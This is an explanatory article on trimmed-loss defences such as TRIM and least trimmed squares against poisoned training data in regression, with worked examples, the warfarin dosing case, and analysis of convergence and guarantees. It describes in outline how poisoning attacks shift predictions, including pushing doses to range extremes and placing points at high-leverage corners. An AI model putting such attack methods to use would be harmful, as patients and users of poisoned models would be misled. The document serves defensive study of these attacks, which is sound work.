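# Trimmed-loss defences against poisoned training data in regression: how they work and where they fail

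## Regression, poisoned training data and the size of an error

A trimmed-loss defence fits a regression model to data that an attacker may have tampered with. It fits the model, sets aside the training points that the model predicts worst, refits to the rest, and repeats until nothing changes. Statisticians had long used the same idea, called least trimmed squares, to protect estimates against recording errors and unusual observations. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) turned it into a security measure called TRIM, which is still the best-known version.

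### Fitting a line

Regression is machine learning that predicts a number, such as a price, an interest rate or a dose. Each training example pairs input features x with an observed response y. Linear regression predicts the response as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b, and training chooses w and b. A point's residual is its observed response minus the prediction. Ordinary least squares, the simplest method, chooses the w and b that minimize the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared residuals.

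Least squares fits the line y = 0.5 + 1.4x to the four training points (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 6). Its predictions are 1.9, 3.3, 4.7 and 6.1, so the residuals are 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, and the MSE is 0.05. An attacker then adds a fifth point at (5, 0), where this line predicts 7.5. Because residuals are squared, a residual of size 7.5 adds about 56 times as much to the total squared error as a residual of size 1, and least squares can lower the total a good deal by tilting the line towards the new point. The new fit, y = 3.5 − 0.1x, has a negative slope, and the MSE on the four genuine points rises from 0.05 to about 3.4.

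Real datasets often have dozens or hundreds of features, and least squares will use the spare weights to fit noise in the sample. Ridge regression and LASSO reduce this by penalising large weights. Both minimise the MSE plus λ times a penalty term, so a larger λ gives a stronger penalty. In the form that Jagielski and colleagues use, the ridge term is half the sum of the squared weights and the LASSO term is the sum of their absolute values. On the four genuine points above, either penalty reduces the slope from 1.4 to 1.0 when λ = 1. When λ = 3.5, ridge leaves a slope of 0.58, while LASSO sets it to exactly zero, which is why analysts use LASSO to drop features. Neither penalty identifies bad training points.

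### What a poisoner wants, knows and can do

Data poisoning means supplying or altering training examples to change the fitted model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Such attacks are possible because many models learn from outsiders' data. For example, security firms retrain their models on threat reports from shared platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit reports.

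An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, is meant to raise the model's error on inputs in general, in the extreme case until the model is useless. A targeted attack, or integrity attack, is meant to change the predictions for chosen cases or a chosen group and leave the rest unchanged. The difference matters to a defender because routine monitoring usually reveals a large general loss of accuracy, as NIST notes, but may miss wrong predictions for a few people.

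Jagielski and colleagues write both indiscriminate and targeted attacks as one optimisation problem with two levels. On the inner level, the learner fits the model that minimises the training loss on the genuine and poisoned points together. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned points to maximise the fitted model's error on a separate set of untainted data. An indiscriminate attack maximises the error over that whole set, and a targeted one maximises it only on chosen cases. Their experiments covered only indiscriminate attacks, so their results for TRIM may not hold for targeted ones.

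Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and even the fitted parameters. Researchers assume this much knowledge mainly to test a defence against the worst case. The meaning of "black-box" varies more. Jagielski and colleagues apply it to an attacker who lacks the training set but knows the features and the algorithm and can collect a substitute dataset. NIST would class this attack as grey-box. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, use the term more strictly. Their attacker also has a small substitute dataset but does not know what type of model the victim will train.

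Papers usually assume that the attacker can add p points and set their features and responses freely within an allowed range. This is typically the range of the genuine data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The restriction is realistic because a recorded room temperature of −400 degrees, an example from Müller and colleagues, would immediately raise suspicion. The attacker still has more freedom in regression than in classification, because a response can take any value within that range, while a classifier's training labels come from a short list.

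With n genuine points and p poisoned ones, the training set holds N = n + p points. Researchers measure the size of an attack in two ways. The poisoning ratio, α = p/n, is the number of poisoned points per genuine point. The poisoning rate, p/N, is the poisoned share of the whole training set, and equals α/(1 + α). If an attacker adds 250 points to 1,000 genuine ones, α is 0.25 but the poisoning rate is 250/1,250, or 20%. The five-point example above has the same proportions. The two measures are close for small attacks (an α of 0.02 is a rate of 1.96%), but at α = 1 the rate is only 50%. Jagielski and colleagues' text gives the rate as n/N, a slip for p/N.

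Experiments rarely use a poisoning rate above 20%. The usual justification is that an attacker who submits crowdsourced data or network traffic controls only a small part of the total. Jagielski and colleagues add that at higher rates, learning an accurate regression model becomes ill-posed, if not infeasible.

### Warfarin

Researchers have used the dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to show what poisoning could do outside a benchmark. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form. The right dose differs widely between patients, and Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity*, count complications from wrong doses among the most common reasons for emergency room visits. Some dosing formulas are linear regression equations. The review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* explains that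 these equations combine genetic test results with clinical factors.

The public dataset for this task comes from an international consortium and covers about 5,700 patients. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a sample of it with their strongest attack, which improves the poisoned points in repeated small steps, and compared the predicted doses with the original ones. With no defence in place and a poisoning rate of 20%, the predicted doses changed as follows.

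| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

Under LASSO, half of the patients had their predicted dose changed by 139% or more. The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so each is the minimum change for a given share of patients. The median original dose was 30 mg a week, and a patient on that dose whose prediction rose by 139% would get about 72 mg. A smaller attack, at a poisoning rate of 8%, still changed the predicted dose by at least 75% for half of the patients.

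The experiment Müller and colleagues ran two years later is more worrying because they used a poisoning rate of only 2%, whereas a medical consortium would probably notice 20%. Their attack selects patients from the substitute dataset whose dose is nearest one end of the allowed range and moves the dose to the opposite end. The team trained seven types of model and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the residuals without squaring. The median across the models rose from 8.49 to 11.07 (the paper gives no unit). The number of patients with an acceptable prediction, meaning one within 20% of the true therapeutic dose, fell by about 21% in the median model.

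According to the paper, the dataset had 59 contributors, so the average contributor had supplied about 1.7% of it, close to the 2% the attack needed. Another review, *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, counts 22 research groups in the consortium, which would make the average share about 4.5%. On either count, a single participant could supply 2% of the data. Both experiments used copies of the data, and the harm to patients is inferred from the models' predictions, assuming no doctor questions a strange dose.

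### The premise about residuals, and three earlier remedies

Many defences assume that poisoned data looks different from ordinary data, which NIST gives as the insight behind methods that clean a training set before use. Trimming applies this idea to regression by assuming that a poisoned point will have a large residual. Harmful points with small residuals will stay in the training set, and the defender will throw away good data unless most genuine points have small residuals.

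It is reasonable to expect the harmful points to stand out. Jagielski and colleagues worked out that, for ordinary least squares, an attacker does more damage by moving a poisoned response away from the line that the genuine data alone would give. They also argued that poisoned points close to the genuine ones can safely remain, because such points contribute little to the poisoning.

The defender has only a line fitted to all the data, not the line that the genuine data alone would give. In the five-point example, the poisoned point lies 7.5 below the original line but only 3.0 below the line fitted with it included, and the genuine point (4, 6) now has a residual of 2.9. The poisoned point still has the largest residual, but only by 0.1. A large residual also doesn't prove that a point is poisoned, since a patient with an unusual metabolism may have one too.

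Huber's loss, the oldest of trimming's common rivals, keeps every point but limits the influence of those that fit badly. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992; first published in 1964) treated the simpler problem of estimating the centre of contaminated data, using estimators that lie between the mean and the median. In regression, the loss on a residual r is r²/2 up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With the threshold at 1, a residual of 7.5 gives a loss of 7, compared with about 28 under the squared version. Huber regression was one of the seven models in the 2020 warfarin experiment, and its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. It is known to be weak against points with extreme features, where it has no advantage over least squares.

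Fischler and Bolles published RANSAC in *Random Sample Consensus* (1981) for image analysis, where the software that locates landmarks in a picture sometimes makes gross mistakes. The method fits a model to as small a random subset of the data as possible, then counts how many of the other points fall within a set tolerance of the model. If enough do, it refits the model to all the points within the tolerance. Otherwise, it draws another subset.

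Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) judges a training example by how much it harms the trained model, rather than by its residual. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They trained a filter on 20 messages with and without the suspect message, compared the mistakes on 50 others, repeated this five times, and rejected the suspect if it made the filter clearly worse. In a small test, RONI caught every message from an indiscriminate attack and flagged no innocent ones. In this kind of attack, the attacker fills spam with dictionary words so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail. RONI could not identify the messages in a targeted attack on one particular future email, because the harm they cause may not appear in any message the defender already has.

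## How the trimming algorithm works, step by step

The defender cannot fit the line that the genuine data alone would give without knowing which points are genuine, and cannot pick out those points without the line. Trimming therefore has to find both together. Jagielski and colleagues write this as one minimisation with two unknowns. The first is the model's parameters, w and b, written together as θ. The second is a set I of n training points. The task is to minimise

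L(I, θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w), summed over the points i in I,

where I can be any n of the N training points and Ω(w) is the ridge or LASSO penalty. This is the trimmed loss. With λ = 0 the problem is least trimmed squares.

Minimising over θ and I together is hard, although each is easy to find when the other is fixed. With I fixed, finding θ is an ordinary regression. With θ fixed, the best I is the n points with the smallest residuals, because the penalty does not depend on which points are in I. One method certain to work is to fit a separate regression to every possible set of n points and keep the best, which is how *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) describes exact least trimmed squares. With 1,000 genuine points and 250 poisoned ones, however, there are about 10^270 sets to try.

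The minimisation is a search for the n points that best fit a single model, and it uses no information about who supplied them. The defender hopes that those points are mostly genuine.

### The loop

TRIM avoids searching through every possible subset of the training points by alternating between two easy steps: fitting a model to one subset, and selecting the points with the smallest losses under that model. It takes the N training points, the number p of poisoned points and a regression method, and runs as follows.

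1. Choose n = N − p of the training points at random.
2. Fit the regression to them.
3. Use the fitted model to predict all N points, including those left out, and compute the residuals.
4. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals.
5. Refit the regression to those n points and record the loss, R.
6. If R equals the value from the previous pass, stop and return the model. Otherwise go back to step 3.

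Step 3 considers every training point, so a point that TRIM discards in one pass can return in the next. TRIM can therefore recover from wrongly discarding a point, which the common practice of fitting once and permanently deleting the outliers does not allow. Unlike RANSAC, TRIM draws a random subset only once, then uses each fitted model to select the next subset.

The random start gives no protection. If 250 of 1,250 points are poisoned, a random 1,000 will contain about 200 of them, the same 20% as the full training set. The first model is therefore about as distorted as one with no defence, and any improvement has to come from the later passes.

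The algorithm needs p as an input, but a defender rarely knows it. Jagielski and colleagues also require α < 1, so that most points are genuine.

### Why it stops

Write I₁, I₂ and so on for the sets that TRIM keeps on successive passes, θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the fitted parameters, and Rᵢ for the recorded loss L(Iᵢ, θᵢ). Then

Rᵢ = L(Iᵢ, θᵢ) ≤ L(Iᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) ≤ L(Iᵢ₋₁, θᵢ₋₁) = Rᵢ₋₁.

The first inequality holds because refitting makes θᵢ the best fit to the set Iᵢ, so the old parameters cannot have a lower loss on that set. The second holds because reselecting fills Iᵢ with the n points that have the smallest residuals under the old parameters, so the old set cannot have a lower loss under those parameters. The loss therefore never rises from one iteration to the next.

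R also cannot keep falling forever. Each set of n points has one lowest achievable loss, so if TRIM returned to an earlier set, it would repeat an earlier value of R, which is impossible while R is still falling. There are finitely many sets of n points, so R must eventually stop falling, at which point TRIM stops. The only limit Jagielski and colleagues give on the number of passes is the number of these sets, C(N, n). Their printed proof has some subscript errors, but the argument holds.

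When TRIM stops, refitting the model to the selected points cannot lower the loss. If the best fit is unique, selecting different points without changing the model cannot lower it either. Changing the points and the model together might still lower the loss.

### Five points and a wrong answer

For example, suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, for which least squares gives w = Σxy/Σx². The genuine points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) lie on y = x. The attacker adds (5, 0), and TRIM keeps four of the five points, so there are five possible starting subsets, each leaving out one point.

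| Point left out at the start | First slope | Sum of squared errors on the four points | Size of residual at (4, 4) | Size of residual at (5, 0) | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 0.54 | 13.43 | 1.85 | 2.69 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2) | 0.51 | 12.75 | 1.96 | 2.55 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) | 0.46 | 11.41 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| (4, 4) | 0.36 | 8.97 | 2.56 | 1.79 | 0.36 |

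Three of the starts include the poisoned point and still recover, because it has the largest residual under the first fit. TRIM drops it, refits to the four genuine points and gets a slope of 1 with no error. The start without (3, 3) barely succeeds, since the poisoned point's residual is 2.28 and the next largest is 2.17.

TRIM fails when it starts without (4, 4). The first fit has a slope of 14/39, or about 0.36, which leaves a residual of 2.56 at the genuine point (4, 4) and 1.79 at the poisoned point. TRIM therefore keeps the same four points, gets the same line, and stops with the poisoned point still included. The squared errors of the kept points sum to 8.97, compared with a best possible sum of 0.

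For a slope w between 0 and 1, the residual at the poisoned point (5, 0) has size 5w and the residual at (4, 4) has size 4(1 − w), so the poisoned point has the larger residual only when w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. The sum of the four smallest squared residuals has two minima in this range, 0 at w = 1 and 8.97 at w = 0.36. The second is a local minimum, which means the sum is lower there than at nearby slopes but not the lowest overall. Between the two, the sum rises to 9.26 at w = 4/9. TRIM only moves to slopes that lower the sum, so it cannot cross even this small rise from the local minimum.

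The algorithm keeps the poisoned point because its large x value gives it a strong influence on the fitted line. Statisticians measure this influence with leverage, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a point's own response determines the model's prediction at that point. In the failing set, the leverage of (5, 0) is 25/39, or 0.64. A line fitted to the other three points would miss (5, 0) by 5, but including the point in the fit reduces the error to 5 × (1 − 25/39) = 1.79.

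A ridge penalty can make more starts fail. With λ = 1, the start without (3, 3) gives a first slope of 21/48, or 0.4375, just below 4/9. TRIM now drops (4, 4) from that start too, so two of the five starts fail.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest trimmed loss. In the unpenalised example, three independent starts all fail with probability (1/5)³, or 0.8%, and a loss of 0 is easy to tell from 8.97. TRIM as published uses a single start. Jagielski and colleagues say that it finds only a local minimum, and they rely on experiments to show that this does little harm. Restarts help the defender find a lower trimmed loss, but that removes the poison only if the genuine points give the lowest loss.

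### From least trimmed squares to TRIM

The objective is more than thirty years older than TRIM. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) was looking for a regression method with a high breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its correct value. One bad point is enough to do this to least squares, and also to Huber's method, which is vulnerable to extreme features. The highest possible breakdown point is 50%, because nobody can tell the good data from the bad once more than half of it is bad.

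Rousseeuw's main proposal was to minimise the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, which gives a breakdown point of 50%. He tested it on 30 good points scattered around the line y = x + 2 and a cluster of 20 bad ones centred on (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method and two of its refinements gave nearly the same line. The least-median line had a slope of 0.97.

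In this test, the largest residuals under the least-squares fit belonged to good points. An analyst who fitted once and deleted the points with the largest residuals would have thrown away good data, and so would the first pass of a TRIM run that started from a similar line.

With clean data, the least-median estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of points, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator*, explain that only a handful of points, those at the edge of the better-fitting half, determine the least-median line. Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in the same article as the least-median estimate, minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, so all the points it keeps affect the answer. Its error shrinks with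 the usual square root of the number of points, and its breakdown point is about (N − h)/N for h between N/2 and N. TRIM's n corresponds to h, so keeping 80% of the points gives a breakdown point of about 20%. This figure applies to the true minimum and guarantees only that the error stays finite.

The least trimmed squares estimator was for years difficult to compute. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (Zuo, 2022) lists several approximate methods, including one that Hawkins published in 1994. The most widely used is FAST-LTS, from *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets* (Rousseeuw and Van Driessen, 2006). Its core is a "concentration step", which takes a fitted model, keeps the h points with the smallest residuals, and refits the model to them. This is the same alternation as steps 3 to 5 of TRIM, and it never raises the loss, for the same reason.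 *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* traces the idea to a method for estimating covariances that Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published in 1999.

FAST-LTS differs from TRIM in how it starts. According to *High-Breakdown-Value Estimation*, part of the manual for the commercial statistics package SAS, the software draws only as many points as the model has coefficients, fits the model to them, keeps the h points with the smallest residuals and takes some concentration steps. It repeats this from many random draws and keeps the solutions with the lowest sums. Rousseeuw and van Driessen report that the method typically finds the exact answer on small datasets. It is also available in R, a free statistics language, and Zuo credits fast, accessible software with helping to make least trimmed squares one of the most popular robust regression methods.

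Security researchers took up the idea shortly before TRIM. In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017), Liu, Li, Vorobeychik and Oprea proposed a trimmed form of principal component regression, which replaces the features with fewer, combined ones before fitting. Their guarantees assume that the feature table has low rank, meaning that a few combined features can reproduce it. Three of the four later co-authored the TRIM paper, which lists low rank among the assumptions that real data usually fails to meet.

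Jagielski and colleagues say their method draws on robust statistics. They describe their main contribution as applying trimming to penalised linear regression in an adversarial setting and showing that it works better than other defences. They also drop the assumptions about how the data is distributed and prove an error bound that holds for any choice of poisoned points.

### How many starts are enough

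Small starts are appealing because some of them will contain no poison. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random draw of k points has about a 0.8^k chance of being entirely genuine. With one point drawn per coefficient, a model with 10 coefficients needs 41 draws for a 99% chance of at least one clean start, and a model with 20 coefficients needs about 400. The warfarin data has 167 features once the categories are coded as numbers, so a model with a constant has 168 coefficients and would need about 10^17 draws.

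A start does not have to be clean, as the five-point example showed. The statistician David Olive and a co-author found that small random draws alone are useless in high dimensions when contamination is heavy, but that adding concentration steps lets the method handle such contamination if the bad responses fall on random points. If they fall on points with high leverage, the method still fails.

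Random recording errors will often meet that condition, but an attacker has reason to break it. Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the allowed feature range, and their faster attack rounds features to those corners, where points tend to have high leverage. Success on ordinary outliers is therefore weak evidence of how well trimming handles poisoned data, although TRIM mostly did well against such attacks in their tests.

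### Finding the true minimum

Exact methods can find the best set of n points without trying every set. For any fitted line, the n points with the smallest residuals are those between two parallel lines, equally far above and below it, that are just far enough apart to enclose n points. Mount and colleagues show that for a model with k coefficients, including the constant, the number of different sets that such a band can enclose grows no faster than N^(k+1). The best set must be one of these, so an algorithm can go through them in order, updating the least-squares fit with little computation as one point enters or leaves the set.

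For a line with a slope and a constant, their method takes time proportional to N². For three or more coefficients, the time grows as N^(k+1). Klouda (2010), in *BSA- exact algorithm computing LTS estimate*, gave another exact method that works under very weak assumptions about the data. This kind of guarantee is of no practical use with many features. The house-price data in the TRIM experiments has 275 features after coding, and N^277 is far larger than the number of subsets an exhaustive search would check.

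Much faster exact methods may be impossible. Mount and colleagues prove a lower bound of about N^k on the running time for a close relative of the problem, which adds up absolute residuals instead of squared ones. They conjecture the same bound for least trimmed squares, but their proof depends on the absolute values. The proved bound rests on an unproved assumption about the problem of deciding whether any k + 1 of N points lie on a common hyperplane.

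Suppose the defender discards a fixed share of the points and accepts a loss within some factor of the minimum. Under the same assumption, the time still grows at least as fast as N^(k−1), however large the factor. The same limit applies if the defender insists on the minimum loss but keeps slightly fewer points. If the defender relaxes both requirements, a quick method is to draw a random sample, solve the problem exactly on the sample, and use that model for the full dataset. For fixed tolerances and a fixed number of coefficients, the time is then roughly proportional to N, though it still rises exponentially with the number of coefficients. Keeping slightly fewer points sacrifices little, since the defender is usually guessing p anyway.

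Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, have made the largest recent advance in exact solvers. They study a variant that adds a penalty μ for each discarded point instead of fixing how many to discard. The optimal solution then keeps points with absolute residuals smaller than √(2μ) and discards those with larger ones. This variant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

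Meng and colleagues' solver uses branch and bound. It splits the problem by deciding whether to keep or remove a point, calculates the lowest loss each branch could reach, and abandons any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. Earlier solvers of this type treated the points separately and struggled beyond about 100 points and 10 coefficients. The new solver also uses the fact that keeping a point restricts the coefficients to a band of values. If the bands for two kept points do not overlap, it abandons that branch at once. With this check, the search tree grows polynomially with the number of points for a fixed number of coefficients.

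On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, the new solver came within 1% of a proven optimum in one minute, while none of the competing methods did so in an hour. The worst-case limits were very pessimistic. For one dataset with 86 points and 7 coefficients, the geometry allows about a billion regions, but a commercial solver using the new formulation finished after examining 15,000 branches.

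A defender with a few thousand records and twenty features can therefore now check how far a TRIM run is from the best possible trimmed loss. This was infeasible when TRIM appeared, and it still is for data with hundreds of features. The check is worth making because, as Meng and colleagues point out, the global minimum of least trimmed squares has good statistical properties that a local minimum may lack. They cite Gómez and Neto (2025) for evidence that alternating methods can end up far from the optimum on difficult data. Mount and colleagues, by contrast, call the inputs behind their own lower bounds "rather pathological" and say that FAST-LTS is accurate on typical data, but an attacker can choose data that is not typical.

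### Does TRIM take exponential time?

In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) claim that in the worst case TRIM may have to go through every subset of n points, which would take C(N, n) passes. They were proposing a faster rival called Proda, and they list this result among the contributions they prove. However, their argument is a single sentence based on inspecting the algorithm, and they do not construct a dataset on which this happens.

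The proof that TRIM stops gives C(N, n) as an upper limit on the number of passes, but it doesn't show that TRIM ever takes that many. The hardness of exact computation doesn't show this either, because it concerns finding the true minimum, and TRIM can stop early at a local one. In the five-point example, the run that failed kept its starting set throughout.

The geometry of Mount and colleagues gives a much lower limit on the number of passes. After its random start, TRIM always keeps the n points with the smallest residuals under some model, so a band can enclose each set it keeps. TRIM never repeats a set while the loss is falling. With k coefficients, the number of passes therefore grows no faster than N^(k+1), leaving aside degenerate arrangements of the points. For a line with a constant and 1,250 points, the limit is on the order of two billion passes, compared with 10^270. For any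 fixed number of features, the worst case is polynomial in N, and the claim of exponential time is wrong. The claim could still be right when the number of features grows with the data, because the geometric limit is then too large to rule out exponential time.

In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM needed a few dozen passes at most and took an average of 0.02 seconds on both the house-price and warfarin data. Those experiments do not rule out an attacker who designs points to slow the algorithm down, but a defender can cap the number of passes. Because the loss falls on every pass, the latest model when the algorithm stops has the lowest loss of the run.

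## What the mathematical guarantees cover

TRIM always stops, and the model it returns has the lowest trimmed loss of the run. This helps the defender only if a low trimmed loss implies a good model. Jagielski and colleagues prove one theorem connecting trimmed loss to model quality, though its conclusion is narrower than it first appears. The theorem requires no assumptions about the poisoned points, so it holds even when the attacker knows all the data and the defence.

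### The theorem and its proof

Let θ* be the model that the regression would fit to the n genuine points alone, and let L be its loss on those points, including any penalty. Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest possible trimmed loss on the poisoned data when the defender keeps n points. Theorem 2 of the TRIM paper states that if α < 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n genuine points for which

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L/(1 − α).

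The proof only requires counting. The n genuine points are one of the sets that the defender could keep, and θ* fits them with loss L, so the lowest trimmed loss is at most L. The set that achieves this lowest loss has n points, of which at most p = αn are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are genuine. D′ consists of (1 − α)n of those genuine points. The squared errors on all n kept points add up to at most nL, since the penalty is never negative. The sum over D′ is therefore also at most nL, because D′ is a subset of the kept points. Dividing by (1 − α)n gives the bound.

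| α | Poisoning rate | Share of genuine points in D′ | Factor 1/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 50% | 2 |

Jagielski and colleagues quote a factor of 1.25 for α up to 0.2. Their experiments use poisoning rates of up to 20%, at which α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The factor multiplies L, so the guarantee is weak when a linear model fits the genuine data badly. Under ridge or LASSO, L also includes the penalty, which can be larger than the error. The four genuine points from the first example, (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 6), have an MSE of 0.25 under ridge with λ = 1, but the penalty adds 0.5, so L is 0.75. With one poisoned point, the theorem allows an MSE as high as 1.0 on three of the genuine points, four times the error of the clean ridge model. Jagielski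 and colleagues accept that the penalty may loosen the bound, but they know of no attack that exploits this.

### From the theorem to a safe model

The theorem applies to the global minimum, which TRIM may not find. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the genuine points lie exactly on y = x, so L = 0 and the model at the global minimum fits at least three of them with no error. The run that stopped at a slope of 0.36 kept three genuine points, and its MSE on those points was 1.92.

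A weaker guarantee holds for any run. If TRIM stops with a trimmed loss of R, then by the same counting argument the genuine points it kept have an MSE of at most R/(1 − α). In the failed run, R is 2.24 and the bound is 2.99. The defender knows R but not L, so cannot tell whether R is low for this data. But if an exact solver certifies that R is at most 1% above the minimum, the theorem holds for that run with the factor 1.01/(1 − α).

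The bound also does not cover αn of the genuine points. The trimmed fit drops one genuine point for each poisoned point it keeps, and it drops the points it predicts worst, so the excluded points are not a random sample. With 1,000 genuine points and α = 0.25, up to 250 genuine points could have errors of any size, and they could all come from one kind of patient.

Jagielski and colleagues extend the bound to the whole dataset with an informal argument. All the genuine data comes from the same distribution, so for small α they expect the error on D′ to be close to the error on all n genuine points, whatever the model and the subset. This is reasonable for a subset drawn at random before fitting, but here the fit selects the subset, and it selects points with small residuals.

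The theorem alone gives a much weaker result for the whole dataset. The MSE of θ̂ on all the genuine points is at most L + αM, where M is its MSE on the omitted genuine points. If responses and predictions lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 1, so with L = 0.01 and α = 0.2 the bound is 0.21, or 21 times L. The paper's informal conclusion, that poisoning can raise the error by a factor of at most 1.25, needs a further assumption about the genuine data.

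### What a bound on the parameters needs

A model may predict D′ well and still have the wrong coefficients. For ordinary least squares, the theorem also leads to a bound on the coefficients, but only if the points in D′ are spread out enough.

Let δ = θ̂ − θ*, and add a final entry of 1 to each feature vector x so that the constant counts as a coefficient. The predictions of the two models differ by x·δ at any point, and so do their errors. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the average of (x·δ)² over D′ is at most twice the MSE of θ̂ on D′ plus twice the MSE of θ* on D′. Each of these MSEs is at most L/(1 − α), the first by the theorem and the second because θ* has a total squared error of nL on all the genuine points. The average of (x·δ)² over D′ is therefore at most 4L/(1 − α).

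The second-moment matrix of D′ is the average of xxᵀ over its points. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min (unrelated to the penalty strength λ), is the lowest average of (x·u)² over D′ for any direction u of length 1. The average of (x·δ)² is therefore at least λ_min|δ|², which gives

|δ|² ≤ 4L/((1 − α)λ_min).

This bound can be very loose. For the four points above without a penalty, L is 0.05. If D′ consists of the points at x = 2, 3 and 4, λ_min is about 0.063, so under the bound the coefficients could be off by up to 2.1, while the slope is 1.4. But when the poisoned point is (5, 0), the true trimmed minimum discards it and the actual error is zero.

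If the points in D′ leave some direction undetermined, λ_min is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. This can easily happen when a dataset codes categories as columns of zeros and ones. For example, if αn or fewer genuine patients carry some gene variant, D′ may contain none of them, and the theorem puts no limit on the coefficient for that variant.

### The breakdown point

If instead every set of (1 − α)n genuine points determines all the coefficients, the smallest λ_min over all such sets is positive and depends only on the genuine data. This gives a single upper bound on |δ| that holds for every choice of poisoned points.

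The breakdown point of least trimmed squares is the smallest fraction of poisoned points that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. If the estimator keeps h of N points, the usual figure is about (N − h)/N. With N − h + 1 poisoned points, every set of h points includes at least one, which the attacker can place anywhere. This figure assumes that even small sets of genuine points determine the coefficients. When the data has rare categories, the estimator can break down at a much lower poisoning rate.

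Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, show why no method can pass the 50% limit if the attacker sees the data. The attacker picks a different model and replaces half of the responses with that model's predictions. Each half of the data then fits its own model equally well, so no algorithm can tell which half is genuine.

*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) defines the breakdown point more strictly, as the largest share of corrupted data at which the estimator still has a small error given unlimited data.

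### Guarantees when only the responses are false

The first accuracy guarantees for loops like TRIM's assume that the attacker falsifies responses but not features. In the warfarin data, this attacker could change a patient's recorded dose but not the patient's age, weight or genes.

Bhatia and colleagues' algorithm, TORRENT, is almost the same as TRIM, but it starts from a fit to all N points. It keeps a fraction 1 − β of them on each pass, where the trimming fraction β must be at least the poisoning rate.

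The theorem requires that no small group of points have much weight in any direction compared with the remaining points. A group's weight in a direction u of length 1 is the sum of (x·u)² over its points x. Let A be the largest weight, in any direction, of any group that makes up a share β of the data, and let B be the smallest weight, in any direction, of any group that makes up a share 1 − β. The condition is (1 + √2)A/B < 1, if necessary after a linear change of coordinates.

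If the genuine responses contain no noise, the loop then finds the true model to any precision. Only false responses in the kept set can make the refitted model differ from the true one. A false response stays in the next set only if its residual is no larger than that of a genuine point it displaces, and those genuine residuals are caused entirely by the false responses in the previous set. Bhatia and colleagues show that each pass therefore multiplies the total size of the false part of the kept responses by at most (1 + √2)A/B. If this factor is below 1, the false part shrinks towards zero from any starting set, so TRIM cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

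The example with the line through the origin, where TRIM got stuck, fails the condition. With β = 1/5, A is 25, from the poisoned point at x = 5, and B is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, so (1 + √2)A/B is about 2.0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and TORRENT still recovers in this example. Its first fit, to all five points, has a slope of 0.55, which is steep enough for it to drop the poisoned point.

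For Gaussian features, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the condition holds with high probability when β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%, and N is at least a constant multiple of the number of features. A finer analysis could raise this limit to at most about 5%, because above that the condition fails even with unlimited Gaussian data. In simulations, one of their variants worked well with 40% of the responses corrupted. The theory thus explains success only at low poisoning rates, below the 20% that Jagielski and colleagues tested.

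Noise in real responses limits what trimming can achieve. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, analyse the same kind of loop for noise of size σ. They assume that the genuine share of the data exceeds some constant, that the defender keeps fewer points than there are genuine ones, and that every large subset of the features is well conditioned. With d features, N must also be at least of order d log d. Each pass then at least halves the distance to the true model, apart from an added error proportional to σ.

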